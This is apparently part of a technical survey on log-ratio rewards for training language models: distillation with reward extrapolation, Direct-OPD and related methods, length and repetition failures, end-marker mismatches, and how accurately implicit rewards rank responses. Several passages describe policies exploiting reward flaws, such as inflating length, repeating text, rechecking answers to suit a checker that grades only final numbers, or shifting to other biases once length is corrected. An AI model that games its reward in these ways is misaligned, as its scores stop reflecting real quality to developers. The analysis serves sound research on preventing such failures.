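Raising λ favours "Honey and wax", the answer with the highest reward, when the original model is the reference. A uniform reference doesn't subtract the original model's bias towards "Honey", so raising λ favours that answer instead.

In training, each token's score becomes

log( π_teacher / π_θ ) + (λ − 1) · log( π_teacher / π_ref )

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses this form. Yang, Liu and colleagues write it with the signs reversed, as for a loss. If a token has a probability of 0.2 under the reference and 0.6 under the teacher, and the student starts as a copy of the reference, the token's initial score at λ = 1.25 is 1.10 + 0.27. Once the student's probability reaches 0.6, the first term is zero but the second is still 0.27, so training keeps raising the token's probability.

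### Where the supervision comes from

Yang, Liu and colleagues made their teachers from Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, used in its "non-thinking" mode. They trained one copy on 57,000 mathematics problems and another on 25,000 programming problems. A response received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct or its program passed every test, and 0 otherwise. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt (eight here) and compares each one's reward with the group's instead of using a critic.

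The supervision therefore comes from answer keys and software tests, not from people's preferences. During distillation nobody checks the student's answers, so the developer needs prompts but no solutions. The student learns about correctness only through the teacher's probabilities.

The log-ratio recovers the original reward only if the teacher is close to the best policy under a KL penalty. But Yang, Liu and colleagues trained their teachers without that penalty, and Feng and colleagues also omitted it from their reinforcement learning runs. Without the penalty, the best policy would give wrong answers zero probability, so the log-ratios for those answers would be minus infinity. The measured ratios are finite because training stopped before that point.

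Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state in *Waypoint-OPD* that they don't assume the teacher has reached the optimum. It is safer to treat the policy shift as a record of what training changed, and to test whether it makes a good reward.

### Does training past the teacher help?

In the main experiment, the original Qwen3-4B was both the student and the reference. The researchers tested the results on four sets of competition mathematics problems, sampling 32 solutions per problem, and on three programming benchmarks.

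| | Mathematics average | Programming average |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 | – |
| Plain on-policy distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Plain distillation brought the student to roughly the teacher's level, and extrapolation took it 2.0 points above the teacher in mathematics and 0.9 in programming. Values of λ below 1 gave accuracies and response lengths between those of the original model and the teacher. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable, which the next section covers.

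Yang, Liu and colleagues included the extra 100 steps to show that the gain didn't come from an undertrained teacher, but that comparison is too short to rule this out. When they trained teachers for 1,200 steps instead of 500 for mathematics and 300 for programming, the mathematics teacher reached 51.9, well above the 48.0 reached by extrapolating from the weaker teacher. Extrapolating from the stronger teacher gave 52.2, a gain of only 0.3. In programming, extrapolation still added 1.2, raising the score from 63.1 to 64.3. So extrapolation may partly make up for training that the teacher hasn't yet had, using much less compute than completing that training.

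A more practical use is to combine specialists. The researchers trained one student on both kinds of problem and scored each response with the teacher for that subject. With λ = 1.25, the student averaged 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in programming, above both teachers. Plain distillation gave 46.4 and 60.6. A rival method averages the two teachers' weights and extrapolates from the original model's weights, without further training. It scored lower in mathematics (45.0) but slightly higher in programming (62.6).

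Later attempts to reproduce the gain had mixed results. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, used nearly the same models and data. At λ = 1.25, mathematics accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.5%, but programming accuracy fell from 62.6% to 61.7%. The best value for programming was 1.5, which gave 63.6%. Their method always applies the first term of the token score at full strength and reduces the extrapolation term where student and teacher disagree. It reached 47.7% in mathematics and 63.5% in programming without searching for λ separately in each subject.

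The strongest evidence against extrapolation comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*. They tested four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning. At λ = 1.25, the student finished below its teacher every time. With Qwen3-4B, the student's average fell from 62.8 before distillation to 48.8 after.

But plain distillation also lowered that model's score, to 59.2, so something in the set-up hurt both methods. One possible cause is batch size, since Li and colleagues used 16 responses per training step, while Yang, Liu and colleagues used 1,024 at the same peak learning rate. Li and colleagues blame the noise from scoring only the one token sampled at each position, because the extrapolation term's contribution to the variance grows with (λ − 1)². Their measurements don't support this at λ = 1.25, where the fitted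 variance is 0.0086, slightly below the 0.0096 at λ = 1, because the two terms partly cancel. The variance becomes much larger only at higher values of λ.

A small gain from extrapolation is therefore credible in the original setting, but developers can't count on it with other models or smaller batches.

### Whose earlier model to subtract

When the teacher and student come from the same model, that model is the natural reference. When a large teacher trains a smaller student, there are two candidates: the student before distillation, and the teacher before reinforcement learning. The choice makes no difference at λ = 1. At other values, the extra reward with the student as reference has two parts:

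log( π_teacher / π_student ) = log( π_teacher / π_before ) + log( π_before / π_student )

Here π_student is the student before distillation and π_before is the teacher before reinforcement learning. The first part is the policy shift. The second part includes every difference between the two original models, including the larger model's knowledge and the phrases it happens to use more often.

Suppose the larger teacher model gives the word "Therefore" a probability of 0.5 both before and after reinforcement learning, and the student gives it 0.05. If the student is the reference, the reward for the word is log 10, or 2.30, even though reinforcement learning didn't change the word's probability. If the reference is the teacher before reinforcement learning, the reward is zero. Plain distillation already teaches the student to use "Therefore" as often as the teacher does, and extrapolating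 from the wrong reference teaches it to use the word even more.

The less suitable reference, each student's own starting version, still worked in one test by Yang, Liu and colleagues with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. Compared with plain distillation, extrapolation raised the mathematics average from 23.1 to 25.4 for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 42.6 to 45.3 for a 4-billion-parameter student.

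The researchers couldn't test the other reference with that teacher because they had no access to the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning. This is the main drawback of the better reference, since many developers publish only the finished model. The researchers instead used their own 4-billion-parameter teachers with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Switching the reference to the teacher's earlier version improved the average scores in both mathematics and programming, but it takes more computing because a larger model has to process every response.

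The advantage may depend on the rest of the method. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) compared the two references within a method that limits how far the student's target can move from the teacher. Training scored 45.1 with the student's starting version as the reference and 44.3 with the teacher's earlier version, with one run each. This limit may keep the irrelevant differences between the models from doing much harm.

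### Passing the policy shift to a stronger student

Yang, Liu and colleagues' method always includes a pull towards the teacher. That is a drawback if the student is already better, because matching a weaker teacher lowers its performance. Feng and colleagues wanted to run reinforcement learning on a small model, where generating responses is cheap, and use what it learned to improve a larger one. Their method, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), removes the pull and keeps only the policy shift:

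maximise E[ log( π_teacher / π_before ) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_start )

The anchor, π_start, is the student before this training. When it differs from the baseline, π_before, the best policy is proportional to π_start · (π_teacher/π_before)^(1/β).

In the bee example, suppose a stronger student starts at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), with an average reward of 1.5. Imitating the teacher would move it to (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) and lower the average to 1.06. Applying the teacher's policy shift with β = 1 gives (0.02, 0.15, 0.83) and raises the average to 1.81. The shift helps because reinforcement learning moved the teacher toward higher reward, even though the teacher was worse than the student both before and after training.

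Direct-OPD calculates the policy shift for the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position, weighted by the student's probabilities. This is less noisy than scoring only the sampled token. The student writes at most 2,048 tokens per response in training, though it may write over 31,000 in the tests. The student and teacher need compatible tokens, because the method compares probabilities for the same token.

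The main teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which was produced by training R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model from DeepSeek, with reinforcement learning. This training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, from 28.5% to 51.3%. The table shows how the teacher's policy shift affected three students.

| Student | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
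| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B were already better than the teacher, JustRL-1.5B. When Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B to imitate the teacher by plain distillation, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's. When they instead used the policy shift between the small model's two checkpoints as the reward, the student's accuracy rose to 63.1%. A second pair of small models, with different training data, gave gains of 4.5 to 10.7 points on the two students tested. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on the two policy shifts in turn, and report that a student can accumulate what models learned in different runs.

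To check whether the students were just copying the teacher, the researchers measured how many of each student's most probable tokens were also among the teacher's. This overlap stayed fairly low for the Qwen3 students, which supports the idea that the method transfers a change in behaviour rather than the teacher's whole way of writing.

### The comparison with direct reinforcement learning

Improving Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Feng and colleagues compare the result with that of Polaris, a project that ran reinforcement learning directly on the same model with 32 A100s for at least a week. The four hours cover only the transfer, not the training of JustRL-1.5B, so a developer who can't download both versions of that small model would need more time and compute to train it first.

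In a second experiment that included both stages, the researchers ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps on R1-Distill-1.5B and separately on R1-Distill-7B. At five points in the smaller model's run, they transferred the policy shift it had learned so far to a fresh copy of R1-Distill-7B. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, transfer produced a more accurate 7B model than direct training did.

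The full run took about 160 hours on 32 A100s for the small model and 320 hours for the large one. Adding the four-hour transfer on eight processors gives about 5,150 processor-hours for the transfer route and 10,240 for the direct one. The transfer route therefore takes about half the processor time for a single student, and it saves more if several students reuse the same policy shift. The policy shift after 300 steps was weaker than the later ones, so the small model's run can't be very short.

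Comparing the two methods at the same number of steps doesn't show which would score higher if both ran until they stopped improving. The direct run might also have done better with settings chosen for the larger model. In another test, Qwen3-4B reached 63.5% on AIME 2025 with a policy shift from 100 steps on Qwen3-1.7B, the same level as direct reinforcement learning. This suggests that transfer can match direct training, but not that it generally exceeds it.

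Hou and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud separately tested Direct-OPD with larger student models. Their teacher was a Qwen3-4B model whose average score on seven mathematics tests had risen from 24.8 to 56.1 through reinforcement learning.

| Student | Before | Plain distillation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
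| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

Direct-OPD beat plain distillation for all three students, and again in programming, by 4.4 to 6.7 points. These students were larger than the teacher but started far below its trained level, so imitating it also helped them a great deal. The advantage of transferring only the policy shift was smaller for them than for R1-Distill-7B, which had little to gain from imitating its teacher.

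The last column is Waypoint-OPD, Hou and colleagues' own method, which adds a checkpoint from the middle of the teacher's run. If a token's log-probability rises by 2 in total, it may have risen by 1 in each half of the run, or risen by 4 and then fallen by 2. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints gives the same reward in both cases. Waypoint-OPD compares the changes in the two halves across the student's likeliest tokens, reduces the reward where they agree only partly, and removes it where they conflict. This added 1.6 to 2.2 points in mathematics, but it requires running one more frozen model.

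### Separating direction from distance

Extrapolation requires choosing a direction and a distance to move from the teacher. In the methods so far, one coefficient controls the distance only indirectly. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. If the first has a probability of 0.5 under the reference and 0.6 under the teacher, extrapolating at λ = 1.25 raises it to 0.62. If reinforcement learning had instead raised it from 0.01 to 0.5, the same λ would raise it from there to 0.76. The student moves furthest beyond the teacher where the log-ratio is largest, even if that ratio is unreliable.

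The two decisions are more tightly linked in Direct-OPD. Compared with the teacher, its target adds 1/β times the policy shift and removes the differences between the teacher and the student's starting version. Changing β rescales only the policy shift term, so it changes both the direction and the length of the combined move.

Li and colleagues (September 2026) keep a fixed coefficient but measure the direction of change in the teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer, by comparing them with those of its earlier version. Training then moves the student's hidden states to a point slightly beyond the teacher's. The researchers argue that log-probabilities are a poor measure of the change because the final layer passes much of it on only weakly. Their students averaged higher than the teacher on all four pairs, but on three of them the margin was smaller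 than the typical variation between training runs. On one pair, moving the same distance in a random direction gave 55.0, compared with 56.4 in the direction that reinforcement learning had taken. The method no longer uses a log-ratio as its reward, and it requires all the models to share an architecture.

Fang and colleagues' D²-OPD, from November 2026, still works with probabilities but directly limits how far the target can move from the teacher. At every position, the target's KL divergence from the teacher can't exceed a fixed limit, usually 1 nat. With that limit, the target can give all its probability to one token only if the teacher gives that token at least 37%. The direction of the move combines the policy shift with the gap between the teacher and the student's starting version, with more weight on whichever is smaller at that position. The table gives averages over three mathematics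 tests.

| | Qwen3-8B to 4B-Base | Qwen3-4B to 1.7B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B to 8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.6 | 4.8 | 27.4 |
| Teacher | 77.8 | 34.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain distillation | 27.6 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 32.1 | 20.0 | 33.8 |
| Direct-OPD | 34.1 | 18.3 | 44.5 |
| D²-OPD | 47.2 | 22.3 | 46.3 |

In the last column, no earlier version of the teacher was available, so all three methods used the student's starting version. Extrapolation did worse than plain distillation. Yang, Liu and colleagues had found a gain from extrapolation with the same teacher, but their students had already been through post-training. Here the student was a base model, so the log-ratio also included all the differences between a base model and an assistant.

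Direct-OPD's score in that column has a different explanation. When the baseline and the anchor are the same model and β = 1, its objective is identical to plain distillation. Its 5.6-point lead must therefore come from how it adjusts β during training, other implementation details, or chance.

D²-OPD has the best average in every column, but the limit on distance accounts for only part of its lead. In the first setting, removing the limit lowered the score from 47.2 to 43.3, still far above the other methods. Removing extrapolation entirely lowered it to 34.2. The published settings let the multiplier on the extra log-ratio reach 19, compared with 0.25 for extrapolation at λ = 1.25. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extrapolating more strongly where the teacher and the references differ only slightly, while the limit prevents the most excessive extrapolation elsewhere. Fang and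 colleagues ran each configuration once, on mathematics and with Qwen3 models only. In all three settings, the best student remained well below its teacher.

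## Length growth and other failures when the ratio is maximised

A reward that ranks ordinary responses well can still give bad results when maximised, because training favours whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward overrates. Log-ratio rewards add up over tokens, so long responses can receive more reward. The log-ratio can also be very large for text that is improbable under both models.

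### Why extra tokens add reward

Suppose the SFT model writes a response and the coherent reward scores it. Given the prompt and the text so far, the average score of the next token is

E[ log π_SFT(y_t) − log π_base(y_t) ] = KL( π_SFT ‖ π_base )

This average is never negative, although individual tokens can have negative rewards. In the earlier example, fine-tuning changed the probabilities of two options from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5), so their scores are 0.92 and −0.47. The average score is 0.22 when the options are sampled from the SFT model, and 0.64 after further training moves the policy to (0.8, 0.2).

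The sign of the average score depends on which model generates the text. If the base model generates it, the average is −KL(π_base ‖ π_SFT), which is never positive, so extra tokens lower the total on average. Self-Rewarding PPO starts from the SFT model, where the average score is positive, so extra tokens raise the total on average from the first step.

A simple example shows how strong this incentive can be. At each position, the SFT model and the base model both stop with probability 1% and otherwise choose between two words. The SFT model gives the words equal probability, and the base model slightly favours one of them. The table gives the average response length under the best policy, with π_SFT as the anchor and β = 1.

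| Base model's probabilities for the two words | Average reward per word | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 99 words |
| 0.47, 0.53 | 0.0018 | 155 words |
| 0.46, 0.54 | 0.0032 | 275 words |
| 0.44, 0.56 | 0.0073 | up to the software's limit |

In the last row, each extra word raises the total weight of responses of that length by more than the 1% chance of stopping lowers it, so the best policy almost always continues until it is cut off. Real models differ more at some positions than others, and fine-tuning also changes when they stop, which could offset the effect. But an average gain of less than a hundredth of a unit per word is enough to keep responses from ending naturally.

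### Moving the reward to the last token

Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of growth when they rewarded each token with its own log-ratio. Responses kept getting longer, and performance deteriorated. They found that almost every token had a non-negative reward, while the token that ends a response had no distinctive reward. They report that assigning the sum of the log-ratios to the last token solved the problem.

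The PPO runs used no discounting, so a response receives the same total reward whether the reward is spread over the response or given at the end. The best policy is therefore the same in both cases, and the repair must have worked by changing how PPO estimates each token's contribution to the reward.

To compute that credit, PPO adds the token's own reward to the change in the critic's estimate of future reward. It then adds the same quantity for each later token, multiplied by 0.95 for each step further away. With a perfect critic, each token gets the same credit in both versions. This is because the critic's estimate in the last-token version includes the reward already accumulated, so changes in that estimate replace the missing token rewards. Any difference in credit between the versions therefore depends on the critic's errors.

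Take a response of 100 tokens that each earn 0.1, and a poorly trained critic that predicts 5 at every position.

| Credit for | Reward at each token | Whole reward at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| A token 50 places before the end | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| The token that ends the response | −4.9 | +5.0 |

PPO reinforces continuing and discourages stopping when each token has a separate reward. Giving the reward at the end makes it reinforce stopping instead, and little credit reaches earlier tokens. This could explain why the repair worked, but it also makes the repair fragile, because a more accurate critic should restore the incentive to write more.

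The software may also have helped, if it applied the reward cap mentioned earlier. Unlike the repair, a cap would change the incentive.

Responses probably still grew somewhat longer with the repaired reward, since raw AlpacaEval win rates rose in the medium-overlap runs while length-controlled win rates fell slightly. The paper's results tables don't include response lengths, so they don't show whether longer answers caused this difference.

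### End markers and repetition in other methods

Liu and colleagues' token analysis showed that DPO also makes stopping less likely, especially at small β. But DPO left a larger gap between the end-of-response token's probability after good responses and after bad ones than training without a reference policy did. So the reference policy doesn't prevent length growth, but it seems to help the model identify where stopping is appropriate.

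In distillation, responses lengthen as the reward scaling factor λ rises. Yang, Liu and colleagues found that this continued past λ = 1, and they suggest that the implicit reward's length bias may be responsible. Another, less worrying explanation is that reinforcement learning had already made the teacher write more than the original model, so exaggerating what the teacher learned would produce still longer answers. Some of those answers may need the extra steps.

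Responses can grow until they hit the token limit even in plain on-policy distillation. A positive average score can't explain this growth, because the average score there is minus a KL divergence, which is never positive.

One cause of length growth is that the two models end their text with different markers. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled post-trained teachers into base models in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*. Their Qwen3 base student ended its text with an end-of-document marker, while the teacher usually used an end-of-chat-turn marker. If the student gives its own marker a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives that marker 0.001, the log-ratio for stopping is about −6.7, even if the teacher was also about to stop. The student gave the teacher's marker a probability of around 10⁻¹¹, so it almost never sampled that marker and couldn't learn to use it. During training, the probability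 of the student's own marker fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero.

Telling the software to accept either end marker made almost no difference. Adding up the probabilities of all the end markers before comparing the models largely removed this kind of length growth in Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The configuration files for the two Gemma models listed the same markers, but the models had learned to use different ones, so checking the files wouldn't have revealed the problem. In a separate experiment with another model family, K2-Horizon, the correction didn't remove a later phase of growth.

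The same mismatch could affect the coherent reward in the opposite direction. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a chat marker from 10⁻¹¹ to 0.9, that one token adds about 25 to the reward, possibly more than the rest of the response. Developers who use log π_SFT − log π_base therefore need to check the end marker's score separately, because it may encourage or discourage stopping for reasons unrelated to quality.

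Repetition is another cause. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) studied three student-teacher pairs on mathematics. Training went well at first, but within about 30 steps nearly all responses reached the length limit. Between 30% and 60% had highly repetitive endings, and accuracy dropped sharply. Repetitive tokens eventually made up about 30% of the text and scored four to nine times as high as other tokens.

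When a phrase has already been repeated several times, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition. Suppose the student gives another repetition a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.95. Repeating scores 0.17 and breaking out of the loop scores −1.39. The average score is negative (−0.14), but training still makes the repetition more likely, and the student then generates more text in which repeating scores well.

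Luo and colleagues added a KL penalty towards the initial student, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average accuracy from 28.0% to 29.7%. Adding training on written solutions raised it to 35.7%. Repairing the reward doesn't account for all of that second gain, because supervised fine-tuning alone reached 31.9% with the same base model. But the combination kept repetition close to zero with one teacher, and delayed and reduced the growth with another.

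The same problems occur in larger recent models. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that responses grew rapidly and became repetitive, and that task performance fell, during distillation into Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It addresses both causes described above by leaving special tokens out of the loss and adding a KL penalty towards the student's reference model.

Length can also grow under a reward with no log-ratio. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), a small Llama model trained on arithmetic problems began repeatedly rechecking correct answers, because the answer checker graded only the final number. Its reward fell to 0.072. When the researchers kept the teacher's token scores from being outweighed, the growth stopped and the reward reached 0.822. The log-ratio restrained length in this case because the teacher assigned low probability to the repeated checks.

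### Length bias in rewards for reasoning

Adding up log-ratios also causes problems when developers use the total to judge solutions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LaSeR* that wrong solutions to reasoning problems tend to be longer than correct ones. If a correct solution has 300 tokens with an average score of 0.08, and a wrong one has 600 tokens with an average of 0.05, the totals are 24 and 30, so the wrong solution ranks higher even though its tokens score lower on average.

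Training the log-ratio on correctness labels, as Yuan and colleagues do with their implicit process reward models, can stop it from favouring length in this way. But Gao and colleagues' objection to the step scores applies here too, because labels on whole solutions can correct the total reward for length without making the reward for each extra step reliable.

Requiring a model's log-ratio to match the correctness reward also causes a problem if the same model writes the solutions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β = 0.1. Every correct answer must then become e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as before, while wrong answers keep their old probabilities. If half the model's answers were already correct, the new probabilities would have to add up to about 11,000. Including the constant β log Z(x) makes them add up to 1. According to *LaSeR*, Cui and colleagues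 found in 2025 that ignoring this constant damages the model's ability to generate text.

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, uses implicit process rewards in reinforcement learning, with labels for whole answers. Its results are respectable but don't establish an advantage over simpler rewards. In Luo and colleagues' comparison of models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME averaged 40.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO with an ordinary correctness reward averaged 45.5%, and three other published reinforcement learning projects averaged between 37.4% and 43.8%. The projects didn't all use the same training data, so the differences can't be attributed to the reward alone.

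The *LaSeR* method avoids both problems by using the log-ratio of a single token. After the model finishes a solution, LaSeR looks up the probability that an otherwise unused token comes next. Under the reference model, this probability is below e^−20 and nearly constant. Training raises the token's log-probability by 1/β after correct solutions and leaves it unchanged after wrong ones. With β = 0.1, the probability rises from about e^−20 to e^−10, which is still only 0.00005, so the token can encode the model's assessment of the solution without disrupting the text it generates. The score can't accumulate with length, and log Z is almost exactly zero. Treating log Z as zero requires a large enough β, since at β = 0.05 the required probability would approach 1.

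This removes the arithmetic cause of length bias, and the researchers report accurate self-assessment and better reasoning. But developers can no longer compute the score from any two finished models. They have to train it with an answer checker, much as they would train an explicit reward model, and the model could still learn from the checker's labels that long solutions are usually wrong.

### Large ratios for improbable text

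A log-ratio measures relative change, so a rise in probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ scores 6.91, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 scores only 0.69. Yet the first change is far too small to notice in the model's output. Ordinary training also does little to control probabilities that low, so a high score there may be an accidental side effect of updates made for other text.

The next example compares a good answer with a strange string of tokens, using the later model as the anchor. The last three columns give each response's log-weight under the best policy, before rescaling.

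| Response | Earlier log-probability | Later log-probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | −60 | −50 | 10 | −40 | 0 | 50 |
| Strange string | −300 | −250 | 50 | −200 | 0 | 250 |

The strange string always has the higher reward. At β = 1, the anchor makes it e^160 times less probable than the good answer. At β = 0.2 the two are equally probable, and at β = 0.1 the string is far more probable. Many such strings together can outweigh the good answer at a higher β. Besides limiting style changes, the KL penalty therefore keeps training within the region where the ratio is meaningful.

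Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the instability they saw at λ = 1.5 arose because the student optimised for tokens whose log-ratios were inflated by bias. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing those tokens. λ = 1.5 also isn't always harmful, since Sun and colleagues got their best programming result from extrapolation at that value.

Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Direct-OPD students trained at several fixed values of β. In one setting a larger average reward went with worse accuracy, while in another it went with the best accuracy. The best β also differed between pairs of models. A rising reward during training is therefore not a safe signal for choosing a checkpoint.

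They also varied the maximum length of the responses used in training. After 40 steps, a student trained on responses of up to 2,048 tokens averaged 48.8% on AIME 2024 and 2025, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a limit about three times as long. The second student did worse even though it had moved further in the direction of the policy shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that late in a long response the small models are scoring text unlike their own output, which makes their log-ratios large and unreliable. The gap is equivalent to about two of the 60 problems, so the result needs repeating before anyone treats 2,048 tokens as the right limit. Training on the shorter responses also changed the student's token preferences far beyond the first 2,048 tokens of much longer solutions.

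To avoid choosing a fixed β, Feng and colleagues adjust it during training:

new β = old β × (1 + 0.01 × sign of the average reward)

The controller keeps β between 0.5 and 2.5 and adjusts it using an average over the tokens the student considers most likely in the current batch. If the average is positive, β rises by 1% and pulls the student more strongly towards its starting point. If it is negative, β falls by 1% and the pull weakens. Doubling β takes about 70 steps, so the controller can't respond quickly to a sudden collapse.

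Ordinary adaptive KL control targets a chosen distance from the anchor, whereas this version in effect targets an average reward of zero. As calculated at the start of this section, the small model's text has a negative average policy shift before reinforcement learning and a positive one after it. An average near zero places the student's text between the two on this measure, where both versions of the small model are more likely to give meaningful probabilities, which helps explain the choice of target. In the experiments, the average settled towards zero after an initial correction.

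Zero is still a rule of thumb, because a student could reach it by mixing very good and very bad tokens, and the theory doesn't imply that accuracy is highest there. The controller mainly saves developers from searching for a new β for every pair of models, but they still need problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

### Comparison with explicit reward models

Explicit reward models fail in similar ways. Over-optimisation occurred with explicit reward models in the scaling-law experiments described at the beginning, and with an implicit reward in the wider beam searches with a DPO-trained summariser.

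Using a separate, explicit reward model doesn't automatically remove length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between response length and explicit reward of 0.27 to 0.47 in four comparisons. After the paper's correction procedure, the correlations were 0.31 to 0.50, with a statistically significant increase in one case. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, because fuller answers are often better.

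An explicit reward model favours length only if it learned to in training, but a log-ratio can favour length without having learned to, because it adds up small differences between two models at each token.

In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty limits the log-ratio summed over a response. If the true reward lies between 0 and R, the best policy's total stays between −R/β and R/β, however long the response is. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the total can't exceed 10. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to decide when an implicit reward can replace an explicit one. According to the paper, the limit can fail if the policy collapses or drifts onto unfamiliar text, and methods without a reference policy, such as SimPO, don't guarantee it.

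The limit doesn't apply to the coherent reward, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't optimise a bounded reward under a KL penalty. It also doesn't strictly apply to the distillation teachers discussed earlier, whose developers left out the penalty. In both cases the developer has to add a limit, for instance by capping the total, shortening the training responses or strengthening the anchor.

Correcting for length alone may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias redirects training towards others, for both implicit and explicit rewards. A policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may do so by sounding more confident or adding formatting. Developers who correct for length should compare other features of the responses before and after the correction, and have people or a separate checker judge the quality of the responses.

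## How accurately implicit and explicit reward models rank responses

A developer can test a reward before training a policy on it by measuring its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Ties count as half, and random guessing gives 50% on average. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown scale of a log-ratio and its missing per-prompt constant don't affect it.

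According to *RewardBench* (2024), the first toolkit for benchmarking reward models, annotator disagreement limits accuracy on some older test sets to between 60% and 70%. A reward model can also score well on some pairs simply by favoring longer responses. Shamima tested the rule "pick the longer response" on preference pairs from that benchmark and found that it was 80.4% accurate on the ordinary chat pairs but 29.4% accurate on Chat-Hard, an adversarial set.

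### Matching everything except the scoring rule

Implicit rewards usually score lower than explicit reward models on leaderboards. *RewardBench* reported that DPO models failed to generalise to popular preference test sets and varied more than explicit reward models did. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, tested the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, a DPO model built on Llama 3.1. This reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 64.7% for an explicit Llama-family model of the same size and 70.0% for a leading explicit model built on Qwen3 8B. But different teams trained these models on different data, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

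In a fair comparison, both reward models start from the same language model, learn from the same preference annotations and minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in that the explicit model computes the reward with an added linear layer, while the implicit model computes it from the log-ratio.

Small implementation details can make the comparison uneven. Shamima set out to run it with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 8,000 pairs for each scorer. But the TRL library's reward model trainer drops examples that are too long, while its DPO trainer shortens them, so the explicit model was trained on only 7,520 pairs. Shamima released the models without accuracy figures, before the evaluation had finished.

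### Explicit models ahead on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, they trained implicit and explicit reward models, each on one of three preference datasets. They then tested the models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others. The test data included summaries and answers to web questions as well as chat.

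On familiar data, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model doing better in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90% of them. Across all the settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma 2B, one changing only the prompts and the other only the responses. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had judged. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit model ranked responses more accurately than the implicit one in both tests.

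These experiments used the same data for both kinds of model but different training schedules. The explicit models trained for one epoch, and the implicit models trained for two at a fifth of the learning rate, with β = 0.03. The researchers had searched for good settings using UltraFeedback, so this is a reasonable comparison of the two methods at their best, but it doesn't show what caused the gap. By late 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) listed poor generalisation under distribution shift as a critical challenge for implicit rewards.

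### Does an implicit model have to learn to write good answers?

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. An explicit reward model only has to check responses. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, so it seems to require a model that can also produce good answers. If producing good answers is harder to learn, implicit rewards should be less accurate.

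*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues for this explanation. It reports that generating high-quality answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that accurate ranking doesn't require the ability to generate. Suppose every response to a prompt is either correct or incorrect. Take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), where δ is any positive number, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The implicit rewards are then

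correct responses: δ − β log Z(x)

incorrect responses: −β log Z(x)

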